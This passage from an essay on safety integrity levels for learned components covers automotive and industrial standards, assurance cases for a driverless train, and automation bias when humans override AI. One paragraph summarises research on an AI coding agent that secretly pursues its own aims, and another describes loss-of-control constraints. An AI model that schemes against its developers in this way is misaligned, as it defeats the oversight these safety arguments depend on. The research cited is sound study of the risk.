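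The controllability class is uncertain too. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that the same hazard can have different grades at different levels of automation. They treat driver inattention as a foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2.

The perception software may not be QM even if this feature is. Abbaspour and colleagues write that low-level perception also supports emergency braking and lane keeping, and they rate some types of unintended braking ASIL C. Unless the developers make the functions sufficiently independent, the shared software has to meet the highest of their grades.

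None of this addresses the objection about performance insufficiencies. An ASIL A rating would require methods for avoiding and controlling faults, but it wouldn't show how often the network confuses two neighbouring roads.

### The assumed residual risk

Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk is too high and do not measure it. They give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. Whether the feature misses that target depends on how often each step towards the accident occurs. Here are two made-up sets of figures, counting only collisions:

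| Step | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kilometres on a road close to a motorway | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong offers of the feature per kilometre there | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Drivers who accept | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Accepted offers after which the car leaves its lane | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Drivers who fail to correct it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Collisions per million kilometres | 0.01 | 5 |

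The favourable case is a hundred times better than the target and the unfavourable case is five times worse, so without data on these steps, nobody can tell whether the feature needs the additional requirements. The first row also brings exposure back into the analysis. It is reasonable to leave exposure out of the initial screening, since a criterion per kilometre accounts for how often the situation arises.

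The cause tree has a similar limitation. It shows how a learning problem could contribute to the accident, but Abbaspour and colleagues don't report a network that made this mistake.

The AI requirements are presented as a proof of concept, and some conflict with each other. The module must classify at least 99% of situations correctly and may make at most one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 errors. Another requirement makes the car alert the driver and slow down when the module's confidence falls below 0.80. This doesn't help if the module misclassifies the road with a confidence of 0.80 or higher.

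The study shows that a team can follow the grading rules, reach a QM rating and still have an unanswered safety question. It doesn't show that the feature is unsafe, or how often companies leave that question open. Abbaspour and colleagues say that developers often exclude QM-rated AI from rigorous evaluation, but they don't give a count.

Accidents provide better evidence that such hazards are real. Koopman and Widen cite a US investigation into at least 14 collisions between emergency vehicles and cars with driving automation, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of losses in which the automation operated outside its intended conditions and did too little to keep drivers attentive, rather than a specific, reproducible defect.

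*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers two crashes in 2024. In each, a Ford in hands-free Level 2 mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and three people died in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The investigators found that the circumstances were "likely outside the capabilities" of the cars' collision avoidance systems, which is a performance limit. They also found distraction in both crashes, and impairment and speeding by the Ford driver in one, so the crashes don't show how much perception contributed. The crashes also don't show what grade the manufacturer had given any component.

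### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the ordinary hazard analysis can accept that QM components cause harm and reply that QM never meant "no hazard". The record in the Qualcomm example lists severe injuries as possible, so it is not a finding that the component is harmless.

They can also point out that ISO 21448 has applied to all levels of driving automation since 2022, whatever a component's integrity grade. A proper hazard analysis of the intended function would therefore catch the case, as Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis did. On this view, the mistake is treating QM as an exemption from all analysis, and the remedy is to apply the existing standards.

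The two sides are closer than they seem. Abbaspour and colleagues call for revised safety frameworks, but they describe the problem as a misunderstanding of QM. They recommend applying ISO 21448 to every QM-rated AI perception component, and ISO/PAS 8800 where this reveals a hazard. Defenders could agree to that without changing how anyone assigns grades.

The reply is right about the meaning of QM, but it works only where somebody has to analyse the intended function. ISO 21448 covers functions with complex sensors, which the battery estimator doesn't have. A learned estimator might report too much remaining charge on an unusually cold night, so that the car stops in a motorway lane. Analysts will include this in the fault analysis if they count an inaccurate estimate as a departure from the design intent. If they count only breakdowns and software errors, they may rate the estimator QM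 without considering how accurate it is in the cold.

Some researchers doubt that the existing standards are enough even where they apply. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) argues that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components, although ISO 21448 explicitly includes them. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, report the stronger view that neither standard adequately addresses AI's particular problems. They want safety assurance to rely much more on data, because a learned component's behaviour depends on the data it receives in training and operation. Koopman and Widen question ISO 21448's assumption that developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release.

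### Inadequate specifications under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has no companion like ISO 21448, but its idea of failure is wider. IEC's introductory guide includes incorrect specifications and omitted safety requirements among the causes of dangerous failures, along with broken hardware and software errors. Part 1 also requires analysts to consider hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, not only faults and misuse.

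The interlock on the machine with the rotating blade must stop the blade within one second. If the analysts were wrong and a quick operator can reach the blade in half a second, the interlock could work exactly as specified and the operator could still lose a finger. Someone who applied the definitions in ISO 26262 literally might find no malfunction, since the interlock did what its designers intended. Under IEC 61508, this is a systematic failure caused by a mistake in the specification.

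The wider definition helps less with a learned component. IEC 61508 guards against wrong specifications through analysis, review and validation, which work best when someone can write down the correct requirement. An engineer can correct "one second" to "a quarter of a second", but nobody can write a complete rule for which camera images contain a person, so the training data take its place. IEC 61508 has no equivalent of ISO 21448's systematic search for triggering conditions and unknown hazardous scenarios.

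IEC 61508's safeguards also depend on analysts identifying a safety function. If they exclude a component, nobody writes safety requirements for it or reviews their adequacy.

The result therefore depends heavily on what industrial analysts count as a failure of the controller. Braband and Schäbe's black-box method can include performance insufficiencies, but analysts who ask only what happens when the controller breaks will miss them.

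In the pressure vessel example, misjudgments by an AI controller without a SIL could raise the SIL that its guard needs. The analysts assumed 0.088 dangerous controller failures a year, for which a SIL 2 guard was enough. If that figure covers only faults, and the AI also misjudges an unusual raw material once every two years while working as built, the guard faces about 0.59 demands a year. It may then fail on only 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ of them, which requires SIL 3.

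### Two questions before an exclusion

Before analysts set a learned component aside, they have to answer two questions:

1. Could a fault in the component create a risk that somebody has to reduce?
2. Could the component create such a risk while working as built, by giving a wrong output?

Analysts can exclude the component only if neither a fault in it nor a wrong output it produces while working normally could cause harm. A QM rating, or a calculation that ends below SIL 1, covers only faults unless the analysts explicitly included those wrong outputs.

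If the analysts assumed the worst possible output, as they did for the guarded laser cutter, one argument covers both a software crash and a misjudgment about how to remove a part.

Excluding a component because its dangerous outputs are rare requires separate evidence for the question about faults and the question about performance. Records of hardware failures don't show how a network performs in low sun, and a large set of test images doesn't show how often the computer's memory fails. For the hands-off feature, the answer about faults is no only if E2 is the right exposure class. The question about performance remains open until somebody estimates the residual risk, so the developers can't yet exclude the feature's perception software.

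## The case for arguing safety system by system instead of assigning levels

An automotive grade doesn't show how often a learned component is wrong, so some engineers conclude that asking which level it needs, if any, is the wrong question. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes that developers instead write an *assurance case* for each system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Adler and Klaes work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, and the proposal comes from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI that concentrated on factories.

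### From a level to a list of methods

Adler and Klaes object more to the list of methods that comes with a level than to how analysts choose the level. The tables in IEC 61508 list methods for software that people write, while a trained network is developed in different stages. A committee could write new tables for machine learning, and would presumably want the SIL 2 methods for a network to work as well as those for written software. But the standards don't state how well any software method works. Their failure rates apply only to random hardware faults, so the committee would have nothing to compare the new methods with.

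If the committee used those failure rates anyway, Adler and Klaes expect that learned components would miss them. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a function may fail on between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ of demands, while models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ of their inputs, even after developers have applied many good methods. The best of these models would still fall in the SIL 2 band if every misclassification counted as a dangerous failure, and some are harmless, such as mistaking an empty area for an occupied one. The failure rates are therefore a much stronger objection to learned components at SIL 3 and SIL 4 than at SIL 1, though the lack of anything to compare methods with is a problem at every level.

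Adler and Klaes also think that the standards assume simple safety functions. The traditional protection for a mobile robot is an emergency stop. A learned function could instead steer around a worker, which keeps the goods moving, but it has to predict where the worker will go and allow for whatever a shelf hides from its sensors. Each prediction relies on assumptions about the workplace that engineers may not notice making. For example, if they overlooked cyclists in an open yard, the robot could carry out its evasive manoeuvre exactly as specified and hit one.

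An auditor can check that the developers produced every document the standard requires, but the standard leaves out the argument for why those documents together show that the machine is safe. If that argument assumes simple safety functions and the machine's function is not simple, the machine can be unsafe even when the documents are complete.

### What goes into an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports these with evidence and explicit assumptions. The approach is well established in the nuclear, railway and medical industries, where people usually call it a safety case. The US regulators for medical products and road safety also promote it, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

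Adler and Klaes give the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The supplier claims the report is always correct if some assumptions hold. One assumption might be that the input contains no errors of a certain kind, which the camera's supplier can guarantee in its own assurance case. Another is that an infrared camera can detect the worker's body heat through whatever the worker is wearing. No other component can guarantee this, so it becomes a limit on use, perhaps a rule about clothing. If a frozen-food warehouse buys the machine and its staff wear insulated suits, the assurance case shows which assumption has failed and which claim depended on it. A SIL certificate also holds only under certain conditions of use, but the level itself doesn't record why each condition matters.

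For learned components, Adler and Klaes propose a general structure that developers adapt to their system. The developers first have to show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that they have reduced the consequences of the model's failures as far as is reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. They then make two claims about each model:

- They have reduced the probability of each critical failure as far as reasonably practicable.
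- The remaining probabilities meet a target.

Evidence for the first claim comes from how the developers specified, built, analysed and operated the model. The second claim needs evidence from testing, and both need an argument about the quality of the data.

The target has to be set somehow, though, and the obvious way is with a risk analysis like the one that produces a SIL. Adler and Klaes have therefore replaced the table of methods but kept the risk analysis that comes before it.

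They also want developers to measure whether the claims and assumptions hold, and to keep measuring after release. If the safety case for a yard robot relies on it meeting at most one cyclist a month, the robot can count cyclists. Ten in the first week would show that the assumption was wrong, possibly before anybody was hurt.

### What the workshop reported

Adler and Klaes presented the proposal to experts from industry, German statutory accident insurers, workplace safety and standards bodies, and working groups on safety and AI. Their summary of the discussion doesn't include votes, so it isn't clear how many participants supported the idea. Participants did openly raise several problems.

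Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same safety case, but there are no agreed objective criteria for accepting one. The Zenzic safety case framework defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them in decisions about critical systems. Guidelines for structuring the argument also differ.

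Companies worried about intellectual property, because a complete safety case needs contributions from the supplier, the manufacturer and the operator. A supplier could hide the internal details of its part, but then fewer outsiders could check it for mistakes. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Although a safety case lets developers concentrate on what contributes to safety, working through a checklist takes less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper.

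ExamAI recommended experimental spaces where companies can try the approach and support for writing standards. It also called for a change of culture, in which safety engineers would move away from checklists and AI researchers would adopt more rigorous engineering. Since then, the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 has made an assurance argument part of its approach to AI.

### A driverless regional train

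The German project safe.trAIn worked through a system-specific safety argument for a driverless train whose learned component looks for obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), both of Siemens, describe the argument in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. This is a hard test because railways do not currently use AI for such tasks, where lives are at stake and a high SIL is essential, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

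The safety argument starts with the conditions in which the train is meant to run, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. The claim is that the obstacle detection is safe within that domain because the developers have dealt with every relevant "AI safety concern", an underlying property of AI that could make the system less safe. The project listed 22 such concerns, including inaccurate data labels, overfitting and lack of robustness.

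A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test, so the engineers turn it into sub-goals for this particular train. The sub-goals depend on where a system operates, since fog and heavy rain matter a great deal on a regional line but hardly at all to a vehicle inside a factory. Each sub-goal then needs a *verifiable requirement*, usually a measurement with a threshold. For example, the detector might have to find a person on the track in 99% of test scenes in fog with 200 metres of visibility (the figures are invented). Test results that meet the requirement support the sub-goal, which in turn supports the claim that the detector is robust. An independent assessor examines the whole case before the train enters service, and the operator monitors safety-relevant measurements afterwards.

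The thresholds are the weakest part of this chain. Zeller and Schnitzer admit that engineers often can't determine how a given measurement affects the train's safety, so a team of railway, safety and AI experts has to judge. They also warn that lists of concerns may be incomplete.

For 17 of the 22 concerns, they name methods that can show the developers have dealt with them. Robustness tests and checks of the data labels produce measurements, while reviews and documentation cover concerns such as poor design choices. The other five turned out differently:

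| Concern | Result in safe.trAIn |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | A theoretical argument, but no demonstration |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Not demonstrated; it would need ways to find the corner cases and to recognise unfamiliar scenes in service |
| Uncertainty in the model and the data | Not addressed |
| Data drift | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |
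| Concept drift | Not relevant, because people on the track will not change much in a train's lifetime |

Seventeen out of 22 is a poor measure of how safe the train is, because the missing evidence concerns rare situations, unfamiliar scenes and changes after release, where a missed person seems most likely. Good labels do not make up for that. The project built only an example case of limited scope, and Zeller and Schnitzer describe the available methods without reporting how well the detector performed. Still, a reader can see exactly where the argument lacks evidence, which a rating of QM or basic integrity would not have shown.

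The safe.trAIn project did not abandon levels either. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target, which is the strict end of SIL 1 on IEC's scale. Braband and other colleagues had derived targets for selected automated driving functions, from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

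The target depends partly on how well human drivers perform. If a driver makes an error once in 1,000 hours, matching that rate requires a demanding target. But a study of railway accidents found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which suggests a much easier target. Some of the other 70% are probably due to long braking distances, which a better detector can't shorten.

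Thomas and Conrad think that a learned component on its own might reach only QM or basic integrity, or perhaps a first safety integrity level. The rest of the required integrity has to come from the design around it, such as conventional software that checks its output, different networks that vote, or a comparison with maps. To make the network itself easier to test, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, each with its own requirement and test cases, but this requires more testing. By the rule of three, a target miss rate of 1% needs 300 independent encounters without a miss. Showing this separately in 40 small domains, such as rain at dusk on a curve, would take 12,000 encounters.

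### Models without a fixed function

The train's designers know that their network has to find obstacles, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed task. One company might use it to write up minutes and another to tell technicians how to open a pressurised pipe. A SIL limits how often a particular function may fail in a particular setting, so the model alone can't have one. It also can't be excluded as non-critical, because nobody can say that its worst output is harmless without knowing who will act on it.

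McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it might touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part before anyone has chosen a car for it, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three advised on such an analysis for an electric motor and found it harder than analysing an actual design, because the car might have a motor at each wheel, or one at the back and two at the front, or motors only at the back. A language model has far more possible uses to consider.

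Khlaaf concluded in 2023 that developers should assess a general model separately for each intended use, because the number of possible uses makes a general assessment intractable. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Robots that take spoken instructions present the same difficulty. Hazard analysis normally starts from a list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", and *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this fails when a user can ask for anything.

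AI companies assign levels to general models. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call a potential analogue of safety integrity levels. But these levels depend on what a model could do, such as helping someone make a weapon, and determine which safeguards its developer needs, so a robot manufacturer can't convert one into a permitted failure rate for a gripper.

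Other researchers try to control the system around the model. They use STPA, which examines how a system's controllers interact, to turn each dangerous state of the whole system into a constraint. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they don't, another constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Analysts can write these constraints without listing the model's uses, but enforcing them requires reliable measurements of its capabilities.

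Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a more specific case, in which a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants a general-purpose AI agent to write the robots' code. They examine the danger that the agent secretly pursues aims of its own. One objection they raise to their own argument is that even if RobotCorp discovers this and shuts the agent down, the agent's code may already be in robots that customers are using. They find that RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could include in its own safety case, but that developers do not currently supply these to customers.

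An assurance case makes a general model assessable only for a specific deployment. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the main claim should name the model version, tasks, tools, operating domain and acceptable risk, and the case should say which changes call for a new validation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional cases are largely stable once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, and that generative models disrupt this stability.

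The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but adoption is limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI "remains contested". Feakins and colleagues support the method but criticise how AI researchers apply it. They say many of these cases justify releasing a finished model because its tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

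### Does a music recommender need an assurance case?

If every learned component needs an assurance case, so does a music recommender. Hardly anyone would ask for that, but exempting the recommender requires first finding that it can't hurt people. An exclusion records the same finding. Arguing safety system by system therefore still relies on a threshold, though it places a different obligation on the systems above it.

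Adler and Klaes consider it reasonable to assess every function for safety and to examine in detail the failures of those that might be critical, so their approach still sorts functions by criticality to some extent. The amount of evidence also has to rise with the danger. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers generally require more independent scrutiny as the potential harm grows, and Barrett and colleagues expect much more detailed arguments for more critical decisions. A regulator that divided this rising scale into four steps would be assigning levels again.

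The proponents can reply that their scale needs no step like the one at SIL 1, because a safety case could get shorter as the danger falls. The case for the music recommender might take a few sentences. The claim is that the recommender cannot injure a listener, because it only outputs a list of songs and a separate limiter in the headphones caps the volume. The evidence is the interface specification and a test of the limiter. The case no longer holds if the recommender gains control of the volume, or if a car maker shows its suggestions on a screen that distracts the driver.

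A short safety case like this is useful mainly because it records the conditions under which the component is harmless. A careful hazard analysis also records those conditions, so the two approaches are nearly the same for harmless components. Neither approach prevents a developer from writing a short case for a component that needs a long one.

### Comparing one argument with another

A factory that buys a light curtain can ask for SIL 2 and compare the offers, and an inspector can check the same tables in every plant. Assurance cases may differ in structure, evidence and thresholds, so a reader has to follow each one. They can also be very long. Zeller and Schnitzer point to a published case for a system that brakes for pedestrians. The argument was huge even though the system's operational design domain was very restricted, and it was still unclear whether the argument was complete or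 detailed enough.

Proponents can answer that levels are less comparable than they look. The hands-off feature was rated QM or ASIL A depending on which of two exposure classes was chosen, and a buyer who saw only the level would not know about that choice. Developers would have to defend the choice in an assurance case. The workshop did not have several auditors assess the same case, so it is unknown whether they would disagree more than analysts do about levels.

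Common argument structures would help. Much of the existing research reuses them to save effort and to treat similar systems alike, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could fix the first steps of the argument, so that every manufacturer must prove the same main claims. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes graded levels of trustworthiness alongside assurance cases, which would give buyers a short label and assessors the reasoning behind it.

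Researchers are also trying to automate the work, and *LLMs as Judges* examines whether language models can review assurance cases. This could make long cases practical, but Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. To guard against it, Barrett and colleagues want the person who approves a system to be able to explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and say what they do not understand. They have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

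## Whether a human who can override the AI removes the need for a level

An assurance case for an AI that works alongside people usually includes a claim that they will catch its mistakes. In an ordinary hazard analysis, the same claim can remove the need for a safety integrity level (SIL). Braband and Schäbe write that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them, and they add no further condition. Of the six applications they discuss, only this one has an exemption that depends on what a person will do.

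Suppose an AI fills a fuel tank, and an operator can close the valve by hand at any moment. One day the AI judges the fuel level too low and keeps pumping. The operator will prevent an overflow only if:

- she notices that something is wrong, although a misjudgment sets off no alarm;
- she can check the level in a way that doesn't depend on the AI;
- she has time to close the valve before the tank overflows;
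- she still checks the level after two years in which the AI made no mistake.

A handle on the valve always lets the operator override the AI, but the accident rate depends on how often the operator uses it in time, which the handle doesn't guarantee.

### How a hazard analysis counts on people

Car makers account for the driver through controllability. An annex to ISO 26262 gives rough percentages for each controllability class. In C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm. In C2, between 90% and 99% can, and in C3, fewer than 90% can. The lane-keeping function with the weak steering motor was rated QM because analysts assumed that at most one driver in 100 would fail to hold the car straight.

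When a safety function in a process plant needs an operator to act, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts the operator as part of the safety-related system. It assumes that in a well-designed system the operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim at best one failure in 100. Some companies don't count operators as a safeguard at all, partly because human error rates are hard to measure, according to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a process safety consultancy.

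A C1 rating therefore assumes that ordinary drivers do at least as well as HSE's best operators. This is plausible for a driver who is holding the wheel and feels it turn. A driver with both hands in her lap first has to notice the movement and reach for the wheel, so her situation is closer to a control-room operator's.

Under HSE's figures, analysts may claim no better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an AI without a level, which also limits how much an override can achieve. If the operator catches nine out of ten of these failures, the rest occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in about 114 years of continuous running. If the owner can't accept that rate, an AI without a level and a person watching it are not enough.

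They could claim that their operators do better, but once the claimed failure rate is below one in ten, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system that needs SIL 1 or SIL 2. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same threshold. An alarm and response that reduce the risk by a factor of up to ten form a low-integrity function, while those that reduce it by more count as a safety instrumented system, the process industry's name for a safety-related system. Even a low-integrity function needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm.

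An override can move the need for a level from the AI to the gauge, alarm and valve that the operator needs to override it. If the operator learns about the problem only from the AI's own screen, the AI is also part of the override and still needs a level.

### When an operator counts as a safeguard

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists four conditions for giving an operator credit. The person who responds must not have caused the event. The response must fit within the *process safety time*, the interval between the start of the dangerous condition and the accident. The alarm must be clear, with written steps and a trained operator. There should be evidence that operators reliably detect the problem and act in time. Even then, the usual credit is at most a factor of ten, and a higher one needs a formal analysis of human reliability.

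An AI that only gives advice makes independence hard to achieve. If it recommends opening a valve and the operator opens it, the operator has caused the event and can't also count as the safeguard against it, though a colleague with separate instruments could.

An AI's misjudgment also doesn't alert the operator the way an alarm does. HSE wants a safety alarm to be independent of the process control system, to stay in view while it is active, and to have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. When the AI misjudges a fuel level, its screen looks normal. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to recognise.

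### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished this bias from complacency, the tendency to rely on automation, and explained both by how people divide their attention.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the events they were supposed to notice, while students with it missed about 41% of the events it failed to report. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though completely reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

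Reliability can make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that volunteers who had two other tasks to do caught 82% of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring did well in both cases, so the credit a hazard analysis can give an operator for catching failures depends partly on her other duties.

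Professional experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing both the image and a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

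Training people in the weaknesses of AI isn't a complete remedy either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

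Across all six cases, doctors with error-free advice named the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, and doctors with flawed advice 76.1%. The flawed advice had planted errors in three of the cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the cases with errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether showing sources helps. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The 46 doctors first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their minds. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of those 48, or about 35%.

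Doctors who thought that none of the sources CORA cited supported its wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how doctors judged the sources. Still, a cited source looks like independent information even though the AI selected it, so an operator who checks a recommendation against the evidence that comes with it has not checked it independently.

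It is uncertain how well these results apply to a control room. The experimenters planted errors far more often than a good system would make, which should have made participants more suspicious than real users are. But no patient was at risk, and an operator can get warnings that a written case doesn't offer, such as a smell or an unusual noise. The results don't give a failure rate for the fuel tank's operator, but they make it hard to justify assuming a rate of one in ten without evidence.

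### Better answers on average

People with AI advice often do better overall. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right ones to wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a wider set of trials and meta-analyses, in which doctors with AI help outperformed doctors without it on average on several diagnostic measures, although the size of the effect varied and publication bias was a substantial risk. In a randomised trial from 2026, diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the combination of doctor and AI was not automatically better than the AI alone, as it should have been if doctors caught most of the AI's mistakes and accepted its correct answers.

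The most favourable evidence comes from a randomised crossover trial in lung pathology, where the same pathologists worked with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of those (0.2% of all observations), the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer. These percentages are low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It displayed a wrong prediction 120 times, and the pathologists adopted a harmful error in about one in ten of those cases.

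A hospital or plant can use average performance to decide whether to adopt the AI. A hazard analysis that excludes the AI because a person can override it also needs the share of dangerous errors that people fail to catch, which can be high even when the average improves.

Suppose the AI at the fuel tank makes a dangerous misjudgment once a year, one overflow in 20 ignites and injures somebody, and the owners accept one injury in 200 years. Without the operator there would be one injury in 20 years, so she has to catch nine misjudgments in ten. The table applies failure rates from the experiments to this example:

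| Whose failure rate | Wrong outputs not caught | One injury in |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's typical operator | 10% | 200 years |
| Pathologists with a seldom-wrong AI | 10% | 200 years |
| Doctors using CORA | 35% | 56 years |
| Very experienced radiologists | 55% | 37 years |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 25 years |

The radiologists' figures include mammograms they would have rated wrongly without any suggestion, so the figures overstate the effect of the advice but not how often the human safeguard failed.

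Good design can improve these rates. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. If a plant relied on such a signal to keep its operators alert, the signal would become part of the safeguard, and its errors would need analysis too.

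There has been much less testing of this kind on advice given to process plant operators. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* tests a model but not how operators respond to it, so it does not show how often an operator would act against a falsely reassuring forecast.

### Drivers who could have taken over

Millions of cars have supervised (SAE Level 2) driving systems, which are designed on the assumption that the driver can take over at any time by steering or braking.

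In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision. Investigators identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 70 mph a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts within two seconds and then brakes hard needs about 133 metres to stop. Having enough time and a working brake therefore did not ensure that drivers prevented a crash. NHTSA concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. The drivers in the two hands-free Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated did not brake either.

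A newer investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also requires supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 2.4 million cars in which the system is suspected of failing to detect that the cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to a deeper engineering analysis to assess whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be related, one of them fatal, and six more under review. Tesla's own analysis indicated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

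Relying on the driver to override the system is harder to justify in poor visibility, because glare or fog can affect the driver as well as the cameras. The system is then more likely to make an error, and the driver is less able to catch it.

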